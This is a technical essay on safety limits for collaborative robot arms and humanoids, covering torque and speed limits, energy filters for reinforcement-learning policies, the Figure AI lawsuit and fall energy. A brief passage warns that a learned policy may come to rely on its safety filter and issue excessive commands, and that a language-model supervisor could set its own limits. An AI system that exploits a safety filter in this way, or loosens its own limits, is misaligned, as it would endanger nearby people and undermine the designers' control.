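At full torque, the arm becomes too fast for a trapped hand after turning just a quarter of a degree. The stricter torque limit only raises this to about one degree. A torque limit low enough to keep the arm slow would leave it too weak to be useful, so the elbow needs a separate speed limit.

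For a trapped hand, the permitted elbow speed is the same wherever along the forearm the contact happens. Points nearer the elbow move more slowly but have a higher effective mass, and the two effects cancel out because the hand has to absorb all of the forearm's kinetic energy. For a free hand, the permitted elbow speed is higher when the contact is near the elbow than when it is at the tip.

The speed limit depends on the arm being able to stop. With 7 newton metres of braking torque, the forearm stops within about one degree from 0.78 radians per second, but it needs 23 degrees from 3.7 radians per second. A designer might therefore let the drive use more torque for braking than for pushing. Real arms do something similar. Universal Robots' *UR20 User Manual* (2024) states that joints may exceed their maximum nominal operating torque while stopping.

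### The blow and the push together

So far the torque limit deals with a sustained squeeze and the speed limit with a blow. In practice the motor keeps pushing during the blow. If the drive's push at the contact point is P and the hand behaves like a spring, the kinetic energy and the work done by the push both go into compressing it. Solving for the highest force gives

peak force = P + √(P² + k × m × v²)

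In this formula, k is the hand's stiffness, m the effective mass and v the speed of the contact point. At the trapped-hand speed limit, the term k × m × v² equals 140². With 7 newton metres of external torque, the results depend strongly on the lever arm:

| Distance from elbow | Sustained force | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 140 N | 338 N |
| 10 cm | 70 N | 227 N |
| 40 cm (tip) | 17.5 N | 159 N |

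Each limit is safe by itself at 5 centimetres, but together they allow a peak of 338 newtons, which is above even the limit for a brief contact. Covering the first 10 centimetres brings the peak below 280 newtons and leaves a useful margin in the sustained force, because an unregistered 2-kilogram payload would add 78 newtons at that distance and bring the squeeze to about 148 newtons.

Whether a peak of 227 newtons is acceptable depends on which of the specification's conflicting definitions the designer follows. Svarny and colleagues allow 280 newtons during the first half second, even for a fixed hand. *SafePR* (2025), which tested clamping between the links of a parallel robot, calls it debatable whether such a contact is quasi-static, since a person might pull the hand out, away from the closing joint. To stay under 140 newtons from the first instant, a designer could halve the external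 torque to 3.5 newton metres and reduce the elbow speed to 0.55 radians per second.

There is some evidence that a motor's push matters this much. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, a KUKA iiwa normally stopped when the external torque at a joint exceeded 10 newton metres. When the team switched off both that stop and the cover's stop, the force on the fixed device exceeded 500 newtons even at low speeds. From some slow impacts with the UR10e, the team inferred a mass of 60 kilograms, about five times the calculated effective mass. They suspect the arm's dynamics and controller account for the difference.

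### How well the hand's values hold up

The force limits of 140 and 280 newtons and the stiffness are those Svarny and colleagues take from ISO/TS 15066 for the back of the non-dominant hand. Fraunhofer's tests support the 140 newtons, but their limit for a blunt blow is 250 newtons instead of 280, which would lower the free-hand speed from about 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second.

Some published hand speeds are higher because they are based on different limits. Zanella and colleagues' average speeds for the hand are consistent with limits of about 400 newtons for brief contact and 200 for clamping, which seem to come from multiplying a pressure limit by one square centimetre. These limits would allow the two-joint arm to move at 0.45 metres per second against a trapped hand. The separate force limit of 140 newtons still applies, so the lower speed it gives is the correct one.

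The mass of 0.6 kilograms is the least robust value because it assumes that the hand moves away empty. If the person is holding a 2-kilogram pan, the permitted speed for a hand that is free to move falls from about 1.5 to 0.9 metres per second. ISO makes a similar allowance for the forearm, assigning it 2 kilograms instead of the anatomical 1.4 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

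*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates clamping speeds of 0.13 metres per second for a Universal Robots arm and 0.16 for a KUKA arm. The invented arm may move about twice as fast because its effective mass is about a quarter of the KUKA's. The formula can also be too strict, although it was not in Kirschner and colleagues' trapped-hand tests. Svarny and colleagues found settings in which a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and stay within the force limits.

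If the tip can reach a face, the values for a hand do not apply. Zanella and colleagues give a limit of 0.10 metres per second where a face could be trapped. Adjusted for this arm's lower mass, that limit becomes about 0.15 metres per second, which would halve the elbow speed again.

### The settings and what they cost

This arm needs all three of the joint limits that Hyundai Robotics offers, on position, speed and torque.

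| Setting | Hazard behind it | Task ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| External elbow torque of at most 7 N m | Squeezing a hand between the links or against a fixed object | The elbow can push with only 17.5 N at the tip |
| Cover over the first 10 cm from the elbow axis | High force on a short lever arm | A bulkier elbow that folds less far |
| Elbow speed of at most 0.78 rad/s wherever a hand could be trapped | A blow to a hand that can't move away | A quarter turn takes 2 seconds |
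| Elbow speed of at most 3.7 rad/s in open space | A blow to a free hand | A quarter turn takes 0.4 seconds |
| Elbow always bent by at least 15° | Knee-joint effect | 7 mm of reach |
| Optional stop at 99° between the links | Crushing a hand in the crook | The inner 58% of the working area |

Choosing between the two speed settings requires determining where a hand could be trapped. A safety controller can do this from certified position limits, for instance by applying the lower speed near the table and whenever the links are closing. The arm has to come near the table to put anything down, so the lower speed will apply during much of its work. If a camera and a neural network choose the setting, a network error can make the arm move nearly five times too fast.

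### A longer tool, a heavier payload, a second moving joint

The settings depend on what the arm is carrying. The table below shows them recalculated with the payload at the end of a 20-centimetre tool, treated as weightless, and for a 4-kilogram payload without the tool.

| | Original arm | 20 cm tool | 4 kg payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque to hold the forearm level | 11.8 N m | 15.7 N m | 19.6 N m |
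| Push at the tip from 7 N m | 17.5 N | 11.7 N | 17.5 N |
| Elbow speed, trapped hand | 0.78 rad/s | 0.56 rad/s | 0.59 rad/s |
| Elbow speed, free hand | 3.7 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s | 3.5 rad/s |

If nobody changed the speed setting, the blow to a trapped hand would rise from 140 newtons to about 195 with the tool and 185 with the heavier payload, not counting the motor's push. The heavier payload makes little difference to the blow on a free hand, because the hand is so light that it moves away from either arm. The tool also adds places where a hand can get caught. Universal Robots warns that moving its arm in some directions with a tool attached can create a pinch point.

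If the shoulder moves as well, with the arm straight and both joints turning the same way at 0.78 radians per second, the tip moves at 0.94 metres per second, three times the speed limit for a trapped hand. The effective mass hardly changes (it is 2.6 kilograms if the upper arm also weighs 2 kilograms), so the impact force would be about 410 newtons. Joint limits alone would keep the tip slow enough only if they held each joint below about 0.26 radians per second, even when the other is still.

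Torques do not add up in the same way. When the straight arm pushes sideways with its tip, both joints carry the load, and the first to reach its limit gives way. A strong shoulder therefore can't raise that push above the elbow's limit of 17.5 newtons unless the elbow's brake or a stop holds it in place. The elbow's limit does not protect a person in contact with the upper arm. The shoulder needs about 31 newton metres to hold the whole arm out level, and that torque produces more than 600 newtons at a pinch point 5 centimetres from the shoulder's axis. The shoulder therefore needs its own external torque limit and a cover.

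Limiting the tip's speed is more practical than setting two very low joint speed limits. Universal Robots limits speed at the elbow, the tool flange and user-defined points on the tool. On the two-joint arm, a tip limit of 0.31 metres per second would let the elbow turn at 0.78 radians per second while the shoulder is still, and would slow the elbow only when the shoulder's motion adds to the tip's speed.

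## Reinforcement-learning arms behind an energy filter

The two-joint arm needed a limit on the speed of its tip, which no single joint drive can enforce because that speed depends on all the joints. Researchers who put learned policies on real arms often use an energy filter for this. The filter is software between the policy and the robot that alters commands to keep energy or power under a set bound. Policies can do delicate work behind such filters. The safety guarantees are less convincing, partly because an arm can squeeze someone hard while it is motionless and has no kinetic energy.

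### Taking a screw from someone's palm

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained an arm to pick small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open hand. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the palm, so they aimed for gentle contact, which they defined as a force below 50 newtons.

The policy learned in simulation through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The simulation used a Universal Robots UR3e arm with a two-finger gripper, and a flat 0.5-kilogram plate represented the hand. At each step, the policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and outputs a small displacement, which conventional software converts into joint angles.

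The reward has terms for reaching the hand, limiting the contact force, moving smoothly and taking smaller steps near the hand. Reaching the object earns 500 points. The force term, as published, works out to 50 minus the force in newtons, and it counts double in the version the team chose. The same formula applies above and below the 50-newton threshold, so the reward favours gentler contact but adds no extra penalty for crossing the threshold. A contact at 60 newtons still earns 480 points from the reaching and force terms combined, compared with 580 at 10 newtons.

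Even so, training greatly reduced how often the robot exceeded 50 newtons in simulation. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand did so in 52% of attempts. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. The final policy completed 87% of its attempts, while two established methods that train with explicit safety constraints completed 33% and 56%. The average force was 9.9 newtons with a standard deviation of 14.7, so a few contacts were much harder than the rest. At 0.2%, a robot that did 100 handovers a day would exceed 50 newtons about once every five days.

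### What 0.30 joules allows

Mulkana and colleagues therefore added a filter for use on the real robot. It is based on a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. Here the value is the unused part of an energy budget:

h = 0.30 J − ½ × m × v²

The barrier condition says that h may not shrink faster than a chosen multiple of h itself. If the multiple is 10 per second (an illustrative figure), an arm at rest may gain energy at up to 3 watts, and an arm with 0.03 joules to spare at up to 0.3 watts. An arm at the limit may not gain any energy.

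The filter that runs on the robot is simpler. Every 4 milliseconds it smooths the commanded velocity and compares it with the speed at which the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms carries 0.30 joules:

v = √(2 × 0.30 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.80 metres per second

If the commanded speed exceeds 0.80, the filter scales the command down to 0.80 and keeps its direction. The energy barrier thus limits the commanded speed. The published algorithm reads the arm's actual speed but does not use it in this check, so the filter would not brake an arm that moved faster than commanded.

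The team argues that the energy bound keeps the contact force under 50 newtons because force is the rate at which momentum changes. That rate also depends on the stiffness of the hand, which the filter does not include. The two-mass model can relate the energy bound to contact force, using the earlier values for a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre).

The 0.93 kilograms used for the robot's mass also looks too low, since the gripper alone weighs roughly that much. The UR3e weighs about 11 kilograms. If 10 kilograms of that moves, ISO's rule (half the moving mass plus the load) gives about 6 kilograms with the gripper. The table shows the results at 0.80 metres per second.

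| Robot mass | Kinetic energy | Force on a free hand | Force on a hand resting on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg, as in the filter | 0.30 J | 133 N | 212 N |
| 6 kg, by ISO's rule | 1.9 J | 162 N | 539 N |

All four forces are at least 50 newtons. With the filter's own mass, the claim would hold for a free hand only if the hand were about seven times softer, which would make its stiffness close to the value ISO gives for the abdomen. A palm is fleshier than the back of the hand, but probably not seven times softer.

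A blow to a free hand would stay within ISO's 280-newton limit for brief contact, but a hand on a table would take 539 newtons, nearly twice the limit. The true force may be lower, because ISO's rule tends to overstate the mass. If the mass is 6 kilograms, a 0.30-joule limit allows a speed of up to 0.32 metres per second, and keeping the force on a resting hand under 50 newtons limits the speed to 0.07 metres per second.

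The speed cap also does not prevent slow squeezing. If the policy keeps commanding small downward steps into a hand that cannot move, every command passes the filter while the joint controllers push with increasing force. The arm's force limit then has to stop the squeezing.

### What the trials tested

Mulkana and colleagues compared the policy with and without the filter over 100 simulated episodes, with random variation in the policy's actions. The gripper's speed settled smoothly with the filter, whereas without it the speed kept oscillating and sometimes jumped late in the approach. The comparison graphs show speed and kinetic energy but not contact forces.

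Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with the real arm, all with the filter on. The force stayed below 10 newtons throughout and below 7 in 95% of the trials. This is a good result, but the filter may have contributed little to it. In the two-mass model, 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to a contact speed of about 0.05 metres per second, a sixteenth of what the filter permits. The policy had learned to slow down near the hand, so the trials are probably better evidence about the policy than about the filter.

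The sensor measured force 250 times a second. In the model the blow lasts about 8 milliseconds, so the sensor takes only two or three readings of it and could underestimate the peak force by up to a quarter. That would not change the conclusion much. Omitting pressure matters more. Ten newtons applied through a screw that touches 5 square millimetres of skin is 200 newtons per square centimetre, slightly more than the 190 that ISO allows for clamping on the back of the hand. The team leaves contact area to future work.

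The participants were told to be careful, and some moved their hands to help the gripper. The arm needed this help because only half of its movements in 30 separate reaching tests ended within a centimetre of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter suppressing small corrections. A cap at 0.80 metres per second should not affect slow corrections, so the smoothing step or differences between the simulated and real arm seem more likely causes.

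### A budget that runs down

An energy tank, the running budget described at the start, is a number of joules in software that falls as the controller puts energy into the robot. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combined a tank with a cap on power. A hundred times a second, their controller calculates the power p of the next command, which is force times velocity without its sign, and executes only part of the command if necessary:

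share executed = the smallest of 1, P_max ÷ p, and E ÷ (p × Δt)

new tank level = E − share × p × Δt

E is the energy left in the tank, P_max is the power cap and Δt is the 0.01-second control step.

With made-up values, suppose the power cap is 2 watts and the tank holds 0.5 joules. The policy commands 20 newtons while the hand moves at 0.2 metres per second, which would take 4 watts. The controller therefore halves the force to 10 newtons and subtracts 0.02 joules from the tank for each 10-millisecond control step. At that rate, the tank would be empty in a quarter of a second. With only 0.01 joules left, the controller would allow a quarter of the commanded force, or 5 newtons.

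In this formula the tank's level can only go down, because even energy that flows back into the arm is subtracted. Other designs refill the tank. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) describes one that adds 80% of the energy its corrective torque absorbs to the tank.

An energy tank restricts squeezing better than a speed cap does, because compressing a hand takes work. If the hand's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, reaching 140 newtons takes 0.13 joules and reaching 600 newtons takes 2.4 joules. A tank with 2.4 joules left would therefore allow the dangerous 600-newton squeeze. Once the hand and the arm are still, the power is zero, so holding the squeeze takes no more energy from the tank.

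### Four ways to push a box

Huang and colleagues compared four policies, with and without the tank. Two planned whole movements using movement primitives, which describe a smooth path with a few adjustable weights. The other two chose a new hand velocity at every step.

In simulated box pushing, the smooth-path policy with an energy tank learned quickly and steadily and had the lowest peak power. The smooth-path policy without a tank also learned quickly, but its performance sometimes fell again. The step-by-step policy with a tank learned slowly and erratically, and the one without a tank was the least stable of the four.

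The harder test was a one-metre maze with bends and bumps, through which a Franka arm slid a plastic peg without a camera or map. Training had used only straight corridors. Huang and colleagues ran just the two policies with tanks:

| Real maze | Smooth paths | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Force that 95% of readings stayed below | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power cap | 2.3% | 3.1% |
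| Average progress within the time limit (1 = complete) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Both policies had the same power budget, so the difference in success comes from how they plan movements. The tank intervened often with the step-by-step policy, which made its motion halting. Smooth paths needed less correction. How much a filter reduces performance therefore depends heavily on the policy above it.

Both arms sometimes exceeded the cap, possibly because the formula limits the power of the planned command, while the team measured power from the estimated contact force. An uneven surface can make the two differ. Nobody touched the robot in these tests, so they provide no direct evidence about people.

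### Why a passive robot can still be dangerous

Engineers introduced energy tanks to make robots passive, which roughly means that a robot never generates an unbounded amount of energy by itself. Formally, the energy stored in the system may rise by no more than the energy that flows in from outside:

energy now − energy at the start ≤ energy supplied from outside

Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, explain why putting a controller behind an energy tank is attractive. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, even an unmodelled one, whereas for any robot that is not passive there is some passive object that would make the pair unstable. Energy in the tank counts as energy the system already has, so a controller can use it for any movement while the robot remains formally passive.

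This doesn't limit how quickly the energy comes out. The two-joint arm put 30 joules into its forearm in 0.17 seconds, an average of nearly 180 watts. A tank that started with 30 joules would have allowed the whole swing. Califano and colleagues warn of this kind of discharge and add that refilling the tank during a task can make it worse. Zanella and colleagues note that a generously filled tank doesn't change the commands until it runs out, so it may do little more than make a proof hold.

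A power cap helps, and *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) limits the power drawn from its tank for this reason, but a cap alone is not enough either. At 10 watts, the forearm would gain 1.7 joules in the same 0.17 seconds and the elbow would reach 2.8 radians per second, above the limit of 0.78 for a trapped hand. The arm also needs a limit on its kinetic energy at any moment.

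Somebody also has to choose the tank's energy budget. Tasks such as walking need energy continuously, so a higher-level module, which Califano and colleagues call the supervisor, refills the tank. If a language-model planner is the supervisor, the limit depends on the software it was meant to restrain. Califano and colleagues also ask why designers should use a tank to make a command passive when another filter has already made it safe. For a robot near people, limits on speed, force and power seem more important than passivity.

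### Softening the joints before the limit

The filters from Mulkana's and Huang's teams cut commands when the robot would otherwise cross a limit. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) describes a method that weakens the controller earlier. It starts from an ordinary servo, which pulls each joint towards its target like a spring and resists motion like a damper. Numbers in software, called gains, set the strength of each effect.

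The controller adds the arm's kinetic energy to the energy stored in these virtual springs. As the total L rises, it multiplies the normal gains by

r = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ β)^α)

In the simulations, the limit was 1.5 joules, β was 1 joule and α was 10. With these values, the gains are practically unchanged at 0.5 joules, halved at 1 joule, down to 14% at 1.2 joules and below 2% at the limit. Further terms keep a little stiffness. A separate rule adds damping when the kinetic energy is high, so that a shove does not make the arm move too fast.

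Because the energy total includes the virtual springs, this method also limits how hard the arm can squeeze a person. When a person blocks a joint, the gap to its target grows, the stored energy rises and the joint softens. A spring of stiffness K that stores energy L pushes with a torque of √(2 × K × L). In the simulated arm, with a stiffness of 10 newton metres per radian and a limit of 1.5 joules, the torque beyond gravity cannot exceed 5.5 newton metres, or 110 newtons at 5 centimetres from the axis. The energy limit protects well against clamping only if the arm is already soft, because the same limit in an arm a hundred times stiffer would allow 55 newton metres, or 1,100 newtons at the same distance.

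Saqib and colleagues tested the adaptive controller on one arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot. When the target changed suddenly in simulation, the ordinary controller exceeded the energy limit and settled in 2.09 seconds, while the adaptive one stayed within the limit and settled in 3.21 seconds. On the real robot, the limit was 0.15 joules. When someone pushed the shoulder, the ordinary controller reached 0.17 joules, while the adaptive one stayed below the limit. However, the adaptive controller let the joint move 0.47 radians instead of 0.185 and took 4.3 seconds to recover instead of 1.5.

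The hardware result is based on a small excess and one kind of push. The team acknowledges that a strong enough push can still exceed the limit, that the controller needs an accurate model of the arm, and that limiting energy does not remove the risk of puncture. They did not run a learned policy on top of the controller, so it is unclear how such a policy would cope with an arm whose stiffness keeps changing.

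### Filters and joint limits compared

The table compares these methods with a torque limit in the joint drive.

| | Where it runs | Model it needs | What can disable it | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic-energy cap (ContactRL) | Between the policy and the robot's driver | One mass for the whole robot | Wrong mass, or a command that bypasses the filter | Slower approach, which the team calls minimal |
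| Energy tank with power cap | 100 Hz controller | Arm geometry and a force estimate | Oversized or refilled tank, or a bad estimate | Hesitant motion with a jerky policy |
| Adaptive gains | Software that commands joint torques | Mass and gravity model of the arm | Wrong model or settings, or a strong push | Settling time up by about half in one test |
| Torque limit in the drive | Joint firmware | Motor constant and friction, plus payload if it limits external torque | Faulty current measurement or a changed setting | Weak push at the tip, 17.5 N in the worked example |

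Where the filter runs matters most when the software above it has failed. A filter in the same program as the policy can crash with it or be lost in an update, whereas joint firmware stays in place. Mulkana and colleagues are right that engineers can check their filter without examining the policy, but none of these research filters has the assessed reliability of a certified safety function.

Energy filters have their own advantage, because they can account for the motion of the whole arm. Doing so requires a model of the arm, and a more detailed model has more parameters that can be wrong, including the weight of whatever the gripper is holding.

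More ambitious filters add their own failure modes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* that when a controller has several barrier constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Their method instead checks whether the arm could still brake in time from its current position and speed, and sets torque bounds for every joint accordingly. A neural network trained on 3 million simulated examples predicts whether the arm would hit itself while braking. Its 99.27% accuracy is useful, but about seven errors per thousand predictions is far too many for a final safeguard.

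Contact also complicates the proofs. In their survey of learning for contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot touches something, sticks or starts to slide. A proof that relies on one smooth formula often stops holding at that moment, when a person most needs the protection.

A strict energy filter can disrupt the task when its tank is empty. In a stress test with a depleted tank, the knee exoskeleton controller intervened 2,441 times. The tank's energy never went below zero, as designed, but the tracking error rose to about 0.37 radians (21 degrees). An error that large could itself make someone fall if they rely on the device to place their leg.

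### Training with the limits in force

When a policy is trained without limits, its commands take full effect. If a filter or drive later cuts those commands (saturation), the arm moves less than it would have in training. How much this matters depends on how often the policy uses new measurements. ContactRL's policy computes each step from newly measured positions, so a slower arm mostly just arrives later.

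The filter causes more trouble for a policy that sends commands in batches. If the policy plans 0.4 seconds of movement at 1.2 metres per second and the filter allows only 0.8, the hand ends the batch 16 centimetres short, and the gripper may miss the object or close on somebody's wrist. A policy may also respond to a blocked movement by commanding a larger one, much as a position controller does when it adds up past errors. If its training data include no saturation, the policy has no examples of what to do instead.

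Huang and colleagues kept the tank active during training. They penalized policies for exceeding the power limit, and a breach could end the attempt, so training favored movements that stayed within the limit. Zanella and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a reinforcement-learning policy learned to complete its task under a threshold set by the tank's starting energy. Limits during training also protect the robot and its surroundings, since a policy that is still exploring tries many bad actions.

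The main risk is that a policy learns to rely on the filter. If the filter trims excessive commands and training doesn't penalize them, the policy may issue them all the time, which becomes dangerous when the filter fails or somebody turns it off. A penalty based on the command before filtering discourages this. Designers could also vary the limits during training, so that the policy still works when an installer later chooses a lower limit.

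It is therefore better to train with the limits in force where possible, and to set a separate limit in the drives that works even if the training failed. Training this way makes testing harder, because a gentle policy rarely reaches its limits and a broken filter can go unnoticed for months of normal operation. Engineers need to bypass the policy and send deliberately violent commands to the filter, first with nobody in reach, and repeat this after every software update.

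## Humanoids: the Figure 02 claims and the problem of falling

Almost every robot described so far has a base that stays in place when the motors stop. A two-legged humanoid needs strong motors just to stay upright and falls if they lose power, so its joint limits are harder to choose than an arm's. Public debate about humanoid safety has mostly focused on how hard the robots can hit, largely because of a lawsuit against Figure AI, the company whose robot appeared in the cup example.

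### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

Part of Gruendel's complaint concerns July 2025 tests of how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the main passages. Gruendel alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

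He also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, citing Futurism. But Landymore's Futurism article, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, quotes the complaint's figure of a quarter of an inch.

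According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the suit, Gruendel alleges that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He also says that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

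Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that Figure attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise only weeks earlier. Kalil quotes a post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". This praise counts slightly against his case, although the post was mainly about the robot's battery.

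Figure had not yet filed a response in court when Kalil wrote, soon after the suit began. Even a verdict might not establish how hard the robot hits. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that California protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can break a skull, and Figure could win by showing that it fired him for another reason.

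### What the force figures leave out

"Twenty times the threshold of pain" could mean very different forces for different body parts. If the threshold is Fraunhofer's proposed limit for a blunt impact, twenty times that is 1,600 newtons for the abdomen, 2,600 for the forehead and 9,000 for the end of the dominant index finger.

The threshold could also have been a pressure, in which case the force needed to reach it depends on the contact area. Twenty times Fraunhofer's clamping limit for the forehead is 2,200 newtons per square centimetre. If the pressure were even, it would take 220 newtons to reach that with an edge touching a tenth of a square centimetre, and 4,400 newtons with a flat surface touching 2 square centimetres.

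If both ratios in the complaint describe the same blow, its force is 20 times the pain threshold and more than twice the fracture force, so a skull would break at less than ten times the pain threshold. Using the forehead's limit of 130 newtons as that threshold puts the fracture force below 1,300 newtons. That is plausible for weaker bones of the face, since the DLR team assumed that the upper jaw breaks at 660 newtons, but it seems low for a forehead. The discrepancy may only mean that Gruendel used different reference values, such as a higher pain threshold.

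The measuring instrument could make an even bigger difference. Suppose the robot's fist has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, a head also weighs 4 kilograms and the contact is as stiff as the 150 newtons per millimetre quoted earlier for the skull. The two-mass model then gives three different speeds for the same reading of 2,600 newtons:

| What the fist hits | Speed that produces 2,600 N |
|---|---|
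| A head that is free to move | 4.7 m/s |
| A fixed device as stiff as a skull | 3.4 m/s |
| A fixed device ten times as stiff | 1.1 m/s |

At 1.1 metres per second, the same fist would hit a free head with about 580 newtons. A very stiff force sensor bolted to a wall could therefore read more than four times that force.

The gash in the refrigerator door also doesn't help much in estimating the force of the blow. Such doors are usually thin sheet metal over foam, and the depth of a gash depends heavily on how sharp the striking part was.

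To judge the claims, an engineer would need to know the contact area, the body region, the instrument and the speed. Knowing how the drives were configured would also help. If Gruendel commanded the hardest blow the drives allowed, his result is a worst case for that robot, but if the robot was making an ordinary movement, a faulty policy could command a harder blow.

The allegation is mechanically plausible. The invented two-joint arm also reached 4.7 metres per second, with only 30 newton metres of torque at the elbow. A humanoid with arms strong enough to lift boxes can probably move them that fast unless something limits their speed.

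Figure's newer model, the Figure 03, has foam-padded limbs and hand sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, according to *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a Mondaq article by a product-liability lawyer. In Svarny and colleagues' tests of robot arms, padding reduced the peak force on a movable device by about 40%. If the Figure 03's padding did as well, a blow at twice the fracture force would still be 1.2 times the fracture force. The DLR tests showed that a touch sensor can do little about the first ten milliseconds of a hard blow.

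### Why legs need more torque than arms

An IEEE study group has collected data on more than 160 humanoid models. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average height as 163 centimetres and the average weight as 66 kilograms. When such a robot stands on one bent leg, its knee may be 20 centimetres to the side of the line along which its weight acts. The knee then has to produce about

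66 × 9.81 × 0.2 ≈ 130 newton metres

If the robot stumbles and has to push its body upwards at half the acceleration of gravity, the knee needs about 195 newton metres of torque. The elbow in the worked example could still do light work with external torque limited to 7 newton metres, but a knee with a total torque limit near that could not hold the robot up.

A low torque limit at a humanoid's knee can injure someone. Suppose a person's hand is behind the bent knee, 5 centimetres from its axis, and the drive is limited to 60 newton metres. If gravity closes the knee with a torque of 130 newton metres, the drive cannot counter the remaining 70, which press on the hand with about 1,400 newtons. A higher limit could have let the drive hold the knee open. A cover or a minimum gap protects against this pinch point better than a torque limit does.

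Limiting only the external torque, as in the worked example, is also harder in a leg. The floor pushes on the feet with the robot's weight, about 650 newtons, and each step shifts this force from one leg to the other. A contact monitor has to subtract the floor's push before it can detect contact with a person. Sensors in the feet can help, but a soft carpet or a toy underfoot can still look like contact with somebody's leg.

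The rest of the body needs limits too. If the robot walks into someone's chest with all 66 kilograms moving together, it must be moving at no more than 0.35 metres per second to stay within ISO's 280-newton limit for a brief contact. If the person has their back to a wall, the clamping limit applies, and the maximum speed drops to 0.11 metres per second. At an ordinary human walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the two-mass model predicts about 1,100 newtons, even with no wall behind the person. A real robot's joints would give way somewhat and reduce the force, but most humanoids have hard shells that provide little cushioning.

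A swinging foot moves faster than the body. If each foot is off the ground 40% of the time, it must cover a whole stride in that time, so it averages two and a half times the robot's walking speed. At a walk of one metre per second, a foot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms (an assumed value) has about 9 joules of kinetic energy. That is close to the 10 joules at which the DLR team's simulated forehead broke, and the foot swings at about the head height of a small child sitting on the floor.

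A humanoid's arms and legs probably need different limits. The arms can have low external torque limits and a limit on hand speed. The legs need high torque, so protection has to come mainly from limits on walking and foot speed, covers over the joints, and distance from people.

The arm limits still help if the robot leans its weight into a push. A sustained push through the hand has to pass through the elbow and shoulder, so a weak elbow gives way even if the legs are strong. The exception is an almost straight arm, because of the knee-joint effect.

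Arms sometimes help with balance, though. Prather and Keller's highest proposed locomotion level covers robots that grip supports such as handrails. If a falling robot grabs a rail and hangs half its weight from one hand, with the line of force passing 30 centimetres from the elbow, the elbow needs nearly 100 newton metres of torque. A designer could allow more arm torque during a fall, but then a controller that wrongly detects a fall would give the arms their full strength, perhaps while they are holding someone. It seems safer to keep the arm limits fixed and accept that the robot will sometimes fail to catch itself.

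### The energy of a fall

As with a dropped load, joint limits do not reduce the energy of a fall, which is

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. If the average humanoid's mass is spread evenly along its height, its centre of mass is 0.815 metres above the floor when it stands. A fall to floor level then releases

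66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 528 joules

This is almost 18 times the energy of the two-joint arm's full-power swing. Cadaver skulls rarely broke below 50 joules in the studies the DLR team used.

If the robot topples like a stiff pole hinged at its feet, its head moves faster than its centre of mass. The head's speed v at a tilt of θ from upright is

v = √(3 × g × L × (1 − cos θ))

where L is the robot's height. The table gives the results for the average humanoid.

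| Tilt | Energy released | Speed of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8 J | 0.9 m/s |
| 30° | 71 J | 2.5 m/s |
| 60° | 264 J | 4.9 m/s |
| 90° (on the floor) | 528 J | 6.9 m/s |

A falling robot may hit someone standing close to it early in the fall, when it is still moving slowly, although it could knock them over. It would hit a toddler, or someone lying on the floor, near the end of the fall. The effective mass at the robot's head is then a third of its total mass, or 22 kilograms. If the head landed on an adult's chest, ISO's spring model would give a force of about 5,100 newtons and a compression of about 20 centimetres, nearly the whole depth of the chest. The model is not accurate for such a large compression, but the injury could clearly be fatal.

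Padding cannot absorb all of this energy. Absorbing 528 joules over 2 centimetres of foam would take an average force of 26,400 newtons, and even over 10 centimetres the average would be 5,280 newtons.

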